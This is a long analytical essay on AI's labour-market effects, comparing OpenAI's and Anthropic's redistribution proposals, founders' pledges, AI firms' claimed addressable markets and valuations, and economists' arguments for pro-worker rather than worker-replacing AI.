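In its June public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) devotes one sentence to redistribution. It says it is committed to working on an economic agenda that "contemplates portable benefits, tax modernization, public wealth funds, and adaptive safety nets". It is more definite elsewhere in the document, for example in supporting a federal law on frontier safety that would override state laws on the same risks.

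Goldman (2026) collected reactions to the April paper in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*. Lucia Velasco, an economist who formerly led AI policy at a United Nations office, thought the paper should be taken seriously as a way of setting the agenda, although OpenAI is "the most interested party". Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment said such fundamental changes would not emerge by themselves, and that the paper therefore provided cover for "regulatory nihilism". He wanted the industry to put its lobbying money behind the agenda.

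Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI considered the paper a real improvement but pointed to Leading the Future, a political action committee whose biggest donor is OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The committee has campaigned against Alex Bores, the main sponsor of New York's AI safety law. That campaign is a reason to doubt that OpenAI's political conduct will match the paper, but it doesn't show that OpenAI would fight a wealth fund, because the New York law deals with safety.

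Some evidence points the other way. Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact* that Altman met Senator Bernie Sanders to discuss giving the public an ownership stake in AI companies. President Trump also said he would meet AI executives about "giving back" to the public. Such a stake would cost OpenAI's other shareholders money, but a meeting doesn't commit the company to anything.

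### Anthropic's three levels of unemployment

Anthropic ties its proposals to the unemployment rate, which was 4.3 percent when it published them, according to Fortune (2026). The measures at the lowest level, about 5 percent unemployment, are meant to begin now. Anthropic would extend the investment accounts that the government already opens for newborns to all working-age adults, and let people fund them partly with shares in AI companies. It would also give tax credits to employers that move workers into new roles.

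Another measure for this level is wage insurance. If a designer loses a $60,000 job and finds one that pays $40,000, the government makes up some or all of the difference for a limited time. This encourages her to take the new job, but it doesn't help a designer who can't find one.

If unemployment reached about 10 percent, Anthropic would support extending unemployment benefits and making monthly payments to people who have used theirs up. It would also support rules that slow the pace at which companies replace workers, if the rules applied to every company. It says a firm that slowed down alone would lose its market to the others.

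Once unemployment passed its historical peaks, people would need income support for years. Anthropic lists ways to fund it, including higher taxes on capital gains, taxes on consumption and levies on AI use. It also lists ways to distribute the money, such as a universal basic income or a fund that invests in AI. But it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for this scenario. The framework is therefore most detailed about mild disruption and least detailed about mass unemployment, which is why people ask for a share of the gains. Amodei's essay, published the same day, is a little more definite and suggests taxing "relevant companies" or capital gains to pay for a basic income.

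Anthropic explains why existing taxes would fall short. The United States taxes work more heavily than capital. For example, in a $100 economy where workers earn $60 and pay 30 percent in tax, while owners of capital earn $40 and pay 15 percent, the government collects $24. If AI doubles the economy to $200 but workers' earnings fall to $40, the government collects $36. That is only 18 percent of the economy, down from 24 percent, at a time when many more people need support. *Token Taxes* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes closing the gap with a surcharge on each use of an AI model, which the seller would collect like a sales tax.

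All of these detailed schemes are for Americans. Anthropic says its principles are meant to apply globally, and notes that only 52 percent of the world's people have any form of social protection. OpenAI's mission is to benefit all of humanity, but its proposed fund would pay only U.S. citizens.

### The pledges compared with the wages

Developers and their founders have also promised their own money, which doesn't require a new law. All seven of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. Forbes estimated in January 2026 that each had about $3.7 billion, so together the pledges were worth about $20.7 billion and would leave each founder about $740 million. Fore notes that their fortunes may have been nearly twice as large, because the estimate didn't include a new valuation of Anthropic. Employees have pledged shares worth billions more, and the company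 has promised to match them.

In June, Anthropic added an initial $200 million for research on AI's economic effects and on policies to deal with them. One priority in Anthropic's *Economic Research* is finding ways to give workers a stake in AI-driven growth before disruption arrives. The money pays for research, so little of it would reach people who lose their jobs.

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, has far more. Its shares and rights to further shares were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

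For comparison, if AI replaced ten million American workers who each earn $50,000 a year, those workers would lose $500 billion in wages every year.

| Source of money | Amount | How long it would replace the lost wages |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's research fund | $200 million | 3.5 hours |
| Anthropic founders' pledge | $20.7 billion | 15 days |
| OpenAI Foundation's entire holdings | $167 billion | 4 months |

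Private giving on this scale can't replace wages, and Amodei agrees. Altman's fund would raise almost seven times the lost wages every year. But because it would pay every adult the same amount, the ten million people without jobs would receive only $135 billion of that money.

The Foundation already owns its shares, which gives it one advantage over a promise. Chronicle of Philanthropy puts the Foundation's stake at 26 percent of OpenAI's business, more than the public would get from ten years of Altman's tax. Taylor, in *Built to benefit everyone*, points out that the stake will gain value as OpenAI succeeds. If OpenAI grows rich by automating work, the money available for charity will grow too. This also gives the Foundation a financial interest in OpenAI's success, however the company achieves it.

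People who lose their jobs have no claim on this money, however, because the Foundation chooses whom to support. It gave away about $41 million in 2025, or 25 cents for every $1,000 it held. Don Howard, who runs the James Irvine Foundation, called its initial grants "an embarrassingly small amount". But OpenAI completed the restructuring that created this stake only in 2025, and much of the wealth is unrealized.

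Giving has since increased. In the eight months before December 2026, the Foundation approved $1 billion in grants, about 0.6 percent of its holdings, and paid out several hundred million, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*. In an update, OpenAI listed jobs and economic impact as one of four areas for its early spending, while an earlier $25 billion commitment is for curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI.

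### Why a state would keep paying

Even a generous law would help only as long as governments kept it. Two works from 2025 argue that AI could remove their main reason for keeping it. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that economies and states serve people partly because they need people to run them. As AI takes over that work, institutions could gradually stop serving human interests, even without a sudden takeover. *The Intelligence Curse*, by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares AI to oil. Rulers who live off oil revenue often neglect their citizens because they don't need a skilled and cooperative population to stay rich.

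A government that depends on workers loses money when it treats them badly. If a citizen pays $15,000 a year in tax and costs the government $13,500 in schooling and health care, cutting those services may eventually reduce her earnings and the tax she pays. Once machines do her job, she pays no tax and still costs $13,500. The government now saves money by cutting her support, and she can't go on strike to stop it.

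Amodei shares this worry. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei writes that democracy rests on the population being "necessary for the operation of the economy", and that the social contract may stop working without that leverage. Mowshowitz thinks people will inevitably lose this leverage however wealth is distributed, though he expects enough wealth to give everyone material abundance.

The most natural reply is that people would still have votes. Pensioners don't work either, but politicians are careful not to offend them. The comparison is limited, though, because today's workers expect to become pensioners and so have their own reasons to protect pensions. Votes also count only if soldiers and officials respect the result. In his June essay, Amodei warns that an army of automated drones could obey unlawful orders that trained people might refuse. He wants courts to be able to switch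 such weapons off, and he wants independent checks on both governments and AI companies.

Norway is a more hopeful example. It was a stable democracy before it found oil, and it put much of the revenue into a public fund. This suggests that countries should decide how to share AI's gains while workers still matter to the economy. Anthropic's accounts fit this approach, although the company proposes starting early mainly so that the savings have time to grow. It is harder for a government to take back shares that people already own than to cut a benefit in its next budget.

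Altman wanted a constitutional amendment to fix the range within which Congress could set the tax he proposed. He meant it to stop people from voting themselves more and more money, but the range would also have a lower limit, which could protect the payments. But ownership and a constitution help only if courts and officials continue to uphold them.

Amodei's warning to billionaires about a tax designed by a mob has the same weakness. The rich fear angry crowds because crowds can strike and fill the streets. If AI can do the work and police the streets, the warning loses its force. It is therefore a better reason to pass a tax now than to trust anyone to share the gains later.

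### Income without a job

At Davos, Hassabis said the economics might be easier to solve than the loss of meaning and purpose, which keeps him up at night. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei had worried more about income than meaning, but in June 2026 he called meaning and agency "ultimately more important". Even very large payments would not address the objection that people also want to be useful.

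Both men are optimistic. Hassabis mentioned space exploration, as well as art and extreme sports, which people pursue for reasons other than money. Amodei points out that people still devote their lives to chess and Go, and that others admire them for it, although machines play both better, but few people are admired for their chess. A school bus driver may value her job because 40 children need her to turn up each morning, and a hobby doesn't easily replace that.

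Anthropic's framework comes closer to addressing this loss. For the most severe level of unemployment, it proposes spending part of the gains from AI on human and community-facing work that is short of staff. It acknowledges that one of its reasons is a value judgment, that work gives people something income alone doesn't. These jobs could offer the bus driver a real substitute as long as people need her help. If AI eventually did this work better too, she would probably realize that the government was paying her so that she would feel useful.

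## The critics' explanation: wages are the market

Some critics think developers are building AGI mainly to make money. If a machine could do most economically valuable work, its maker could compete for the money that employers worldwide now spend on wages.

### Why AGI and not just better tools

The physicist Anthony Aguirre makes this argument in Keep the Future Human, which also proposes building narrower tools instead of AGI. He writes that most companies openly say they develop AI to make society more productive and to make money. But AI that falls short of AGI can do both, since it can help people work faster and even displace some of them. Aguirre concludes that companies want AGI in particular because it can "directly, one-for-one, replace workers", and he cites OpenAI's definition of AGI as support.

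Aguirre puts the world economy at about $100 trillion a year. Pay makes up a substantial part of that, and capturing even a fraction of it would bring in trillions. As he describes AI companies' view, nobody will pay thousands of dollars a year for a productivity tool, but an employer will pay that much to replace a worker.

That last claim is too strong. Banks pay more than $20,000 a year for a Bloomberg terminal, which helps a trader without replacing her. An AI tool that makes a $200,000-a-year lawyer 10 percent more productive could be worth about $20,000 a year to her firm, while a system that did all her work could be worth up to $200,000. A company can therefore make plenty of money from tools and still have a reason to want AGI.

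Aguirre thinks money is only part of the explanation. He believes military leaders want AGI before their rivals get it, and that companies and states want the power to decide who can use it.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, came to a similar conclusion from the size of the investment. He told Bloomberg in 2025 that the big companies were betting on AI to replace a great many jobs because that would make the most money. He didn't think their spending could pay off otherwise. In an interview with the *Financial Times* the same year, he predicted that AI would make a few people much richer and most people poorer, and he blamed the capitalist system for this, not the technology.

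### What SpaceX and Anthropic tell investors

Aguirre writes that most companies and investors avoid discussing the replacement of workers in public. Some come close to discussing it when they sell shares. A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a prospectus, and is legally liable for false statements in it. Many companies also tell investors the size of their addressable market, which is the yearly revenue they would have if they won every customer.

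SpaceX, which owns xAI, claimed an addressable market of $28.5 trillion in its 2026 prospectus. It attributed $26.5 trillion of this to AI, including $22.7 trillion from AI for businesses. All listed US technology companies together earned $2.4 trillion the previous year, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is expected to pitch investors a $30tn market opportunity*. SpaceX is therefore almost certainly counting more than what businesses already spend on software.

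In August 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Anthropic was preparing to tell investors that its market was worth more than $30 trillion. Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s $30 trillion market size estimate is outlandish* that the company reportedly reached this figure by counting all the work that AI models could do, rather than adding up sales of software or AI subscriptions. Alex Brunicki, a technology investor at Backed VC, made an argument very close to Aguirre's. He told Nolan that if AI replaces human work from start to finish, its market is "essentially the labor market for that work output".

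Nolan puts world output at $120 trillion a year. Alibaba's Eddie Wu told analysts that about half of output goes to workers. At that share, the world's labour income would be about $60 trillion a year.

| Claimed market | Amount | Compared with world output | Compared with world labour income |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, AI for businesses | $22.7 trillion | 19% | 38% |
| SpaceX, all AI | $26.5 trillion | 22% | 44% |
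| Anthropic, as reported in August | $30 trillion | 25% | 50% |

The two companies' AI markets largely overlap, so their total, which is almost all of the world's labour income, counts the same work twice.

These figures support the critics on one important point, that investors are being told AI can earn money by doing work that people are now paid to do. But the value of that work differs from the value of the jobs that will disappear. If a lawyer's clients buy more legal work, she may keep her hours even though AI does half of it. An investor would count Anthropic's sale the same way if her firm had dismissed her.

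### Why an addressable market is not a forecast

No company wins every customer. In 2019 Uber claimed a market of $6 trillion, which it calculated by valuing all the miles people travel in private cars and on public transport. Five years later most people still drove their own cars, and Uber's annual revenue was about $44 billion, less than 1 percent of that sum.

Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, calls the addressable market a "gaming tool" for founders, venture capitalists and bankers in *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!* (2026). He considers a $22 trillion market for xAI "more hallucination than estimate". Fred Hickey, who writes an investment newsletter, pointed out that Anthropic's figure was almost as large as the American economy, at $32.5 trillion. Brunicki expects professional investors to treat Anthropic's figure as a kind of mission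 statement and to base their own forecasts on contracts and planned products. Anthropic reportedly hopes for annual sales of close to $200 billion by the end of the decade, less than 1 percent of the market it was said to claim.

The wage bill is also a poor guide to developers' revenue because AI may sell for much less than the wages it replaces. An employer has little reason to replace a clerk who earns $50,000 with a system that costs $50,000. If several developers offer equally good systems, competition may push the price down to $5,000. The developer then earns $5,000, the employer saves $45,000 and the clerk still loses her $50,000 job. Brunicki expects this kind of price pressure from specialised models that companies build on cheap open-source systems.

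Early investors who sell their shares at the right moment can profit from the promise of AGI even if it never replaces many workers. Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) that "deep hype" sustains the project. By this he means long-term overpromising, in which stories about the future make a technology that doesn't yet exist seem desirable and urgent. The stories attract venture capital and make regulation look outdated.

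This explanation differs from Aguirre's, which assumes the technology will work. It fits the $30 trillion figure better than it fits Anthropic's sales. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that the company took in that amount in the first half of 2026, about 13.5 times as much as a year earlier. Customers were paying for systems they could already use, though investors may still be paying too much for what those systems will do later.

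### How many wages a $2 trillion company needs

A share price is a better test of what investors expect than an addressable market, because they lose money if they are wrong. Before Anthropic filed its prospectus, rumours put its value at about $2 trillion. Damodaran calculated what the company would have to earn to justify that price. He assumed that investors want a return of 10 percent a year and that Anthropic eventually keeps 30 percent of its revenue as profit after tax. If investors have to wait ten years for the market to mature, the shares must by then be worth

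$2 trillion × 1.10¹⁰ ≈ $5.2 trillion.

Damodaran estimates that the company would need close to $1.2 trillion in annual revenue. That would bring a profit of about $360 billion, so the shares would cost a little over 14 times annual profit. If the wait is 15 years, the company would need close to $2 trillion in revenue.

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that pace, its annual revenue would be $67 billion. To reach $1.2 trillion in ten years, revenue would have to grow by about a third every year. The company has recently grown much faster than that, but few companies sustain that rate for a decade.

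Damodaran repeats the exercise for all companies that sell AI products and services. He values them together at $5 trillion, assumes a lower profit margin of 20 percent, and finds that they would need $5 trillion in annual revenue after ten years. That is about twice what all listed American technology companies earned in the year The Next Web cites, which somewhat supports Hinton's view that the investment can't pay off through ordinary software sales.

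If all of that revenue came from replacing workers, the number of jobs lost would depend on how much cheaper AI was than the people it replaced. The table gives the lost wages as a percentage of today's $60 trillion of world labour income.

| Price of AI for each $1 of wages it replaces | Wages replaced for Anthropic to earn $1.2 trillion | Wages replaced for the industry to earn $5 trillion |
|---|---|---|
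| $1.00 | $1.2 trillion (2%) | $5 trillion (8%) |
| $0.50 | $2.4 trillion (4%) | $10 trillion (17%) |
| $0.20 | $6 trillion (10%) | $25 trillion (42%) |
| $0.10 | $12 trillion (20%) | $50 trillion (83%) |

If AI is cheap, developers can therefore justify their high valuations only by selling an enormous amount of it. Altman hopes for intelligence too cheap to meter. If AI cost a tenth of what people charge for the same work, developers could justify their valuations by replacing most of the world's workers or by selling a great deal of work that nobody pays for today, such as legal advice for people who can't afford a lawyer.

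The true figures would be lower than those in the table, because some revenue will come from such new work and from tools that help people do their jobs. Wages will probably also grow over ten years. But Damodaran, who has no product to sell, observes that the scenarios with the largest markets for AI are also those with significant job losses, including well-paid jobs. An investor who buys at these prices may need something close to that outcome, even without wanting it.

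### Job losses in Anthropic's prospectus

In the prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026, Anthropic wrote that it aimed to help humankind through the arrival of AI and "bring forth an age of miracles". In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Bhaskar Chakravorti (2026), a business dean at Tufts University, finds that the filing's warnings mention job displacement only as a possible cost to Anthropic, not as a harm to the workers who lose their salaries.

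A prospectus is meant to tell investors how they might lose money, so this is weak evidence of indifference to workers. Anthropic had said far more about workers in its economic policy framework in June. Chakravorti objects to what the law leaves out. He proposes that Anthropic publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", on the harm its products could do to everyone else. This would include the loss of skill among people who come to rely on AI, which he says the prospectus doesn't mention.

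Mowshowitz, who also read the filing closely, thinks Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI. The company claims it will lose to its rivals otherwise. The first jobs to change would then be those of its own researchers, who are few and expensive. But the resulting models would be better, and could do more of everyone else's work.

### When AGI meant $100 billion in profits

An agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft gave critics even simpler evidence. The Information reported in December 2024 that the two companies had agreed in 2023 to treat AGI as achieved once OpenAI had systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. They needed a definition because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI. The sum matched the most that OpenAI's earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to receive.

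The clause defined the point at which Microsoft had earned enough, and it is weak evidence of what OpenAI's researchers were trying to build. Profit also doesn't measure how many workers a system replaces. Alphabet made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024, mostly from advertising. A system that replaced millions of people might earn its developer much less if competition kept its price low.

The clause also gave OpenAI a reason to delay declaring AGI if it wanted to keep Microsoft's money, or to declare it early if it wanted to end the partnership. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI. They also extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, including models built after AGI, so the date of a declaration mattered less.

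### What Musk's lawsuit revealed

Investors' expectations don't show what founders want. Better evidence comes from Elon Musk's 2024 lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, in which he accused them of abandoning the company's charitable mission for profit. The case made public what the founders had written privately to each other and to themselves.

In September 2017, OpenAI's founders were negotiating over a for-profit company that could raise more money for computing. Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman that he feared the proposed structure would let Musk end up with absolute control over AGI. He also asked Altman whether AGI was truly his primary motivation and how it connected to his political goals, since Altman's closest colleagues still weren't sure after almost two years of working with him.

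Brockman's private journal also became evidence. In it, he asked himself what would take him to a billion dollars, a question Musk's lawyers emphasized. But a person can want to be rich and still want AI to go well, and in 2017 OpenAI had no product to sell. Altman had already combined the two aims in his 2015 plan for a non-profit with start-up-like pay. He told a US Senate committee in 2023 that he held no shares in OpenAI. That is hard to explain if money was his main motive, but a desire for influence would explain it just as well as a desire to help humanity.

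In May 2026 a jury in Oakland found that Musk had sued too late. OpenAI therefore won without a verdict on whether its founders had put profit before their mission.

The correspondence supports the view that money and control mattered to OpenAI's founders. It gives less support to the claim that they were after the money employers spend on wages. In the best-known messages, they argue about Google, who would be in charge and how to pay for computers, and say little about wages.

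### Revenue as a means

Developers can reply that revenue funds their mission, because frontier models are so expensive to train. Similarly, a charity can run a very profitable shop without lying about its purpose.

Anthropic's reported loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026 supports this reply less than it may seem to. Few people would choose a business with such losses to get rich, but $72.4 billion of the loss was an accounting charge, which arose because notes that investors can exchange for shares had become more valuable. The operating loss was only $693 million, Nolan reports, and operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used.

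Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it. That would pay for many years of safety research without new customers, but not for the computing power Anthropic has promised to buy, which he puts at roughly $800 billion. The company needs about $670 billion more from customers or investors. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, points out that some of its agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand. Even managers who care only about the mission must now sell a lot of AI, and employers are the customers with the most to spend.

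Anthropic admits in the prospectus that this could conflict with its purpose. Mills reports that Anthropic's success depends largely on having the best models, and that the models' abilities may advance faster than the company's safety measures.

### What a public benefit corporation owes to workers

Anthropic can also point to its legal form as a public benefit corporation, a type of company that pursues a stated public purpose as well as profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that this form requires the company to balance the financial interests of its shareholders, "the best interests of those materially affected by our conduct", and its purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

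People who lose their jobs because an employer uses Claude could plausibly count as materially affected, but the law requires directors only to balance those workers' interests against the others. Suppose a new product would earn $1 billion and put 10,000 people out of work. The directors could sell it because it would also speed up medical research, or hold it back to protect the workers. Delaware law would normally protect either decision, as long as the directors were informed and had no personal stake, and a sensible person could approve their choice.

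The 10,000 workers couldn't sue to enforce the balance, because Delaware gives that right only to shareholders with a large enough stake. The company must also report at least every two years on how it has served the people it affects. Chakravorti says Anthropic's reports so far describe its efforts but not their results.

The legal form therefore allows directors to put workers ahead of profit but doesn't require them to. A company can also give up this legal form. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had dropped its status as a public benefit corporation the year before.

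Anthropic's voting rules offer stronger protection against pressure for profit. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can choose most of its board, and the seven founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. Outside shareholders can sell their shares, but they can't outvote the founders to demand higher profits. Mowshowitz reads the rules as letting the founders overrule the trust if employees side with them. Workers elsewhere depend on the judgment of these few people, who could not easily blame shareholders if they put profit first.

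### Aims older than the revenue

Several leaders wanted to build AGI long before it could make anyone rich. Shane Legg was using the term nine years before he co-founded DeepMind, and OpenAI began as a non-profit. Many scientists at the time considered the field fanciful, so someone who only wanted to get rich had safer options.

This is good evidence that the wage bill didn't inspire the goal, but weaker evidence about why companies now pursue it on such a scale. Suppose three founders in 2015 each had a sincere vision of AI: a tutor for schools, a system that designs drugs, and a machine that can do any office job. Over the next ten years, investors put most of their money into the third founder's company because its market is the largest. The wage bill would then explain why her company became the best known, even though she never changed her mind or lied.

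Aguirre's argument explains the funding more convincingly than it explains the founders' motives. He makes a similar distinction, writing that researchers driven by curiosity and idealism are no longer in charge.

### Telling belief from a sales pitch

AI companies profit from professing good intentions whether or not they are sincere, so their statements reveal little about their motives. Damodaran observes that they compete to appear virtuous because customers must trust them with their secrets. A reputation for virtue also helps with hiring. Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September, many of whom joined for its safety mission, and the company warns investors that they might leave if they felt it wasn't living up to its values.

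A company motivated by belief and one motivated by profit would behave differently when the two conflict. Anthropic has faced at least one such conflict. It refused to let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and it now lists its legal fight with the Department of War among the risks it discloses to investors. A company that cared only about revenue would probably have given in.

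However, the refusal concerned surveillance and weapons, and a company can be principled about those while selling software that replaces accountants. An outsider could judge whether a developer means what it says about jobs by looking at how it sells its products, including whether its sales staff promise customers a smaller payroll or more output from the same people. A developer that charges for each human user earns more when customers keep their staff, while one that charges for each finished task earns the same if customers dismiss staff. Developers could also publish how much of their revenue comes from each kind of use.

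The hardest test for Anthropic would be a large contract from a customer that openly plans to dismiss half its workforce. Anthropic would probably accept, since Amodei has said that any competitive AI company will have to serve some such customers.

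## Whether a different kind of AI could bring the same benefits

Some critics accept that AI could cure diseases and make people richer, but they don't think this requires building a replacement for most workers. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in his endorsement of Anthony Aguirre's essay Keep the Future Human, writes that creating AGI is suicidal, that people are doing it because they expect enormous benefits, and that they could have those benefits without it. Several economists also want a different kind of AI, mainly because they worry about wages and power.

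### The Turing Trap

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing a machine's intelligence by whether it could pass for a human in conversation. In *The Turing Trap*, the Stanford economist Brynjolfsson (2022) argues that researchers have tried to copy human abilities ever since, although machines that do what people can't would be worth more.

The trap is a loss of bargaining power. When a machine helps a worker do her job, her employer still needs her, so she can demand a share of what she and the machine produce. Once a machine can do her whole job, she loses that leverage over her employer. *The Intelligence Curse* later argued that she loses leverage over the government too. Brynjolfsson adds that much of the knowledge an economy runs on used to be in people's heads, where nobody else could own it, but a company can own a model that contains the same knowledge.

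He illustrates the lower value of copying with Daedalus, the inventor of Greek legend. If Daedalus had built machines to do every job in ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had plenty of leisure and unlimited clay pots, but their health and living standards would have been far below today's. Most of the economic value created since then comes from new goods and services, which also brought new kinds of work.

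This argument is strong against machines that can only do existing jobs, but much weaker against AGI, which might invent a vaccine and then also do the new jobs that making it creates. Brynjolfsson himself is criticizing human-like AI, and he notes that AGI, taken literally, could solve any problem that a human, an animal or a machine can solve.

His example of a better path is Amazon. Jeff Bezos could have saved a little money by putting robot cashiers in ordinary bookshops. Instead, Amazon offered a far larger selection, customer reviews and shopping at any hour. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) disputes that this was augmentation, and calls the distinction between automation and augmentation "conceptually vague, empirically undertested". Amazon's website helped customers choose books, but it did little for cashiers whose shops closed. The economists Acemoglu, Autor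 and Johnson point out in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (2026) that Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, but most were low-paid warehouse and delivery jobs, many of which automation now threatens.

Brynjolfsson wants developers to build systems that people would use for tasks that are easy for machines and hard for people, such as searching billions of web pages. He doesn't want to slow technology down. Taxpayers would bear much of the cost of his proposals. The United States taxes work more heavily than capital, as Anthropic also points out. In 2021 the top federal tax rate was 37 percent on wages and 20 percent on long-term capital gains. Brynjolfsson argues that this difference encourages companies to automate, and he wants to remove it or perhaps reverse it. He also wants governments to provide or subsidise training, because a company that trains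 a worker may lose her to a competitor.

Developers could also change what they measure. According to *UpBench* (2025), Haupt and Brynjolfsson proposed "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI systems solve tasks together. Competing for the best score on a test of AI alone gives a developer no reason to make its system work well with people. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) also favours testing people and AI together, and acknowledges practical difficulties but holds that they can be overcome.

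### AI for mechanics, electricians and couriers

Acemoglu and his co-authors want AI that makes "human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding worker capabilities". They show what this excludes by imagining three tools for American aircraft mechanics, whose median pay was $79,000 in 2024.

The first tool uses cameras on a hard hat to guide "any kid with a screwdriver" through a repair. Airlines would no longer need trained mechanics, so the job would pay less. The second suggests tests and repairs to a trained mechanic and fills in her paperwork. It helps her handle harder problems, but it also helps beginners do so, and they may now compete with experienced mechanics. The third teaches aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft. Acemoglu and colleagues consider only the third unambiguously good for workers, because it creates expert work that almost nobody does yet, but they admit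 that such tools may be rare.

Some of their examples already exist. Engineers at Schneider Electric use an assistant that drafts maintenance recommendations, and reportedly finish their reports in half the time. A Chinese delivery platform built a chatbot that converts between speech and text for couriers with hearing impairments, who had received worse reviews because they struggled to phone customers. With the chatbot, their reviews caught up with their colleagues' and then surpassed them, apparently because these couriers had more experience.

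Acemoglu and colleagues argue against simply replacing experts with AI that can behave like them, because a replacement has to be almost flawless, while a helper can be useful despite many faults. Suppose an AI system reads 1,000 scans and gets 950 right. On its own, it leaves 50 patients with a wrong diagnosis. If a doctor catches 40 of those mistakes, only ten remain. But if the system gets 999 right, the doctor can correct at most one mistake, and she may do more harm than good if she sometimes overrules a correct answer. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that some combinations of people and AI do worse than one of them would alone.

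Their case therefore depends on AI staying unreliable for some time. In February 2026 they considered AGI a distant goal and thought it foolish to treat its arrival as certain. They have a point even if AGI is fairly close, because tools that help an electrician are useful until it arrives, and for much longer if it doesn't.

They blame employers as well as developers for the shortage of such tools. Suppose a product earns $100, with $60 going to specialised workers and $40 to the owners. A machine that makes those workers easy to replace lowers the total to $90, but it also lowers their pay to $40. The owners now keep $50, so they buy the machine even though it makes the business less productive. A tool that made the same workers more valuable would also strengthen their position in the next pay negotiation.

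Governments would pay for much of the alternative, above all through health care and schools. In 2023 American public insurance programmes paid $2.1 trillion for health care, 43 percent of the national total, and public money covers 92 percent of spending on primary and secondary schools. Medicare could, for example, pay for treatment by nurse practitioners who use AI. The paper cites a 2009 law whose incentives and penalties helped raise the share of American hospitals using electronic health records from about a tenth to nearly all in less than a decade. It also suggests using federal AI research funds, which were almost $3 billion a year between 2022 and 2024. Meta alone planned to invest more than 40 times that amount in AI in 2026, so research grants are unlikely to redirect the industry, though public spending on health care might.

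The economist Gans, in *WTF is pro worker AI*, sees a paradox in their definition. Expertise earns high pay partly because it is scarce, and a tool that gives more people an expert's abilities makes that expertise less scarce. He compares such tools to education. Literate people lost an advantage when everyone learned to read, but nobody concludes that schools are bad for workers. The comparison is fair, though the authors say that a technology can fail their test and still be good for society. Gans also argues that nobody can reliably predict which tools will help workers, and that most of the proposed policies don't follow from any particular market failure.

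The authors' own examples support him on prediction. One is an app that guides cleaners through their tasks and checks the results by camera, which they consider potentially good for workers. Another is Amazon's Flex app, which hires, monitors and dismisses delivery drivers, and which they don't consider good for workers. They guess that the technology differs little between the two and that the main difference is what the employer wants. They also write that pro-worker AI is "not a fundamentally distinct technology". A government could pay a developer to build a helpful assistant that employers then use for surveillance.

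### Taxing some inventions and subsidising others

Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz ask when it is worth giving up some output for technology that raises workers' incomes. Suppose one technology produces $100, of which workers receive $40 and owners $60. Another produces only $95, but workers receive $55 and owners $40. If the government could transfer money without loss, it should choose the first technology and move $17 from owners to workers, which would leave both groups better off than under the second. If half of every dollar were lost in the transfer, the government would have to take $30 from owners to bring workers up to $55. That would leave owners with only $30, so they would be better off with the second technology.

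In the first version of their model in *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) derive a tax or subsidy for each innovation. The amount depends on how the innovation changes the income from each kind of work or capital, how much of that work or capital each person has, and how much an extra dollar matters to that person. An innovation that lowered poor workers' wages would face a tax, and one that raised them would receive a subsidy.

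One of their surprising results is that when a job requires both workers and machines, improving the machines can be better for wages than improving the workers. In a restaurant with a fixed number of ovens, half the cooks may have nothing to do if they all work twice as fast, whereas ovens that work twice as fast could keep twice as many cooks busy.

In INET's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, Korinek suggests building, for example, diagnostic systems whose advice doctors can evaluate and augmented-reality devices that show less-skilled workers how to do complex tasks step by step. The augmented-reality device sounds a lot like the hard-hat tool that would cut aircraft mechanics' pay. Korinek and Stiglitz also gave navigation systems as an example of helpful technology, because these let people with little local knowledge work as drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues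 found that taxi drivers' and chauffeurs' earnings fell from 67 percent of the American average in 2000 to 55 percent in 2018, which they attribute to ride-hailing apps. New drivers gained work while existing drivers lost some of their pay, so both descriptions are accurate, but a government official awarding a subsidy would still have to choose between them.

Companies selling technology that only replaces labour would pay part of the cost through targeted taxes. The public would also pay, by funding research and making up the revenue lost to lower taxes on labour.

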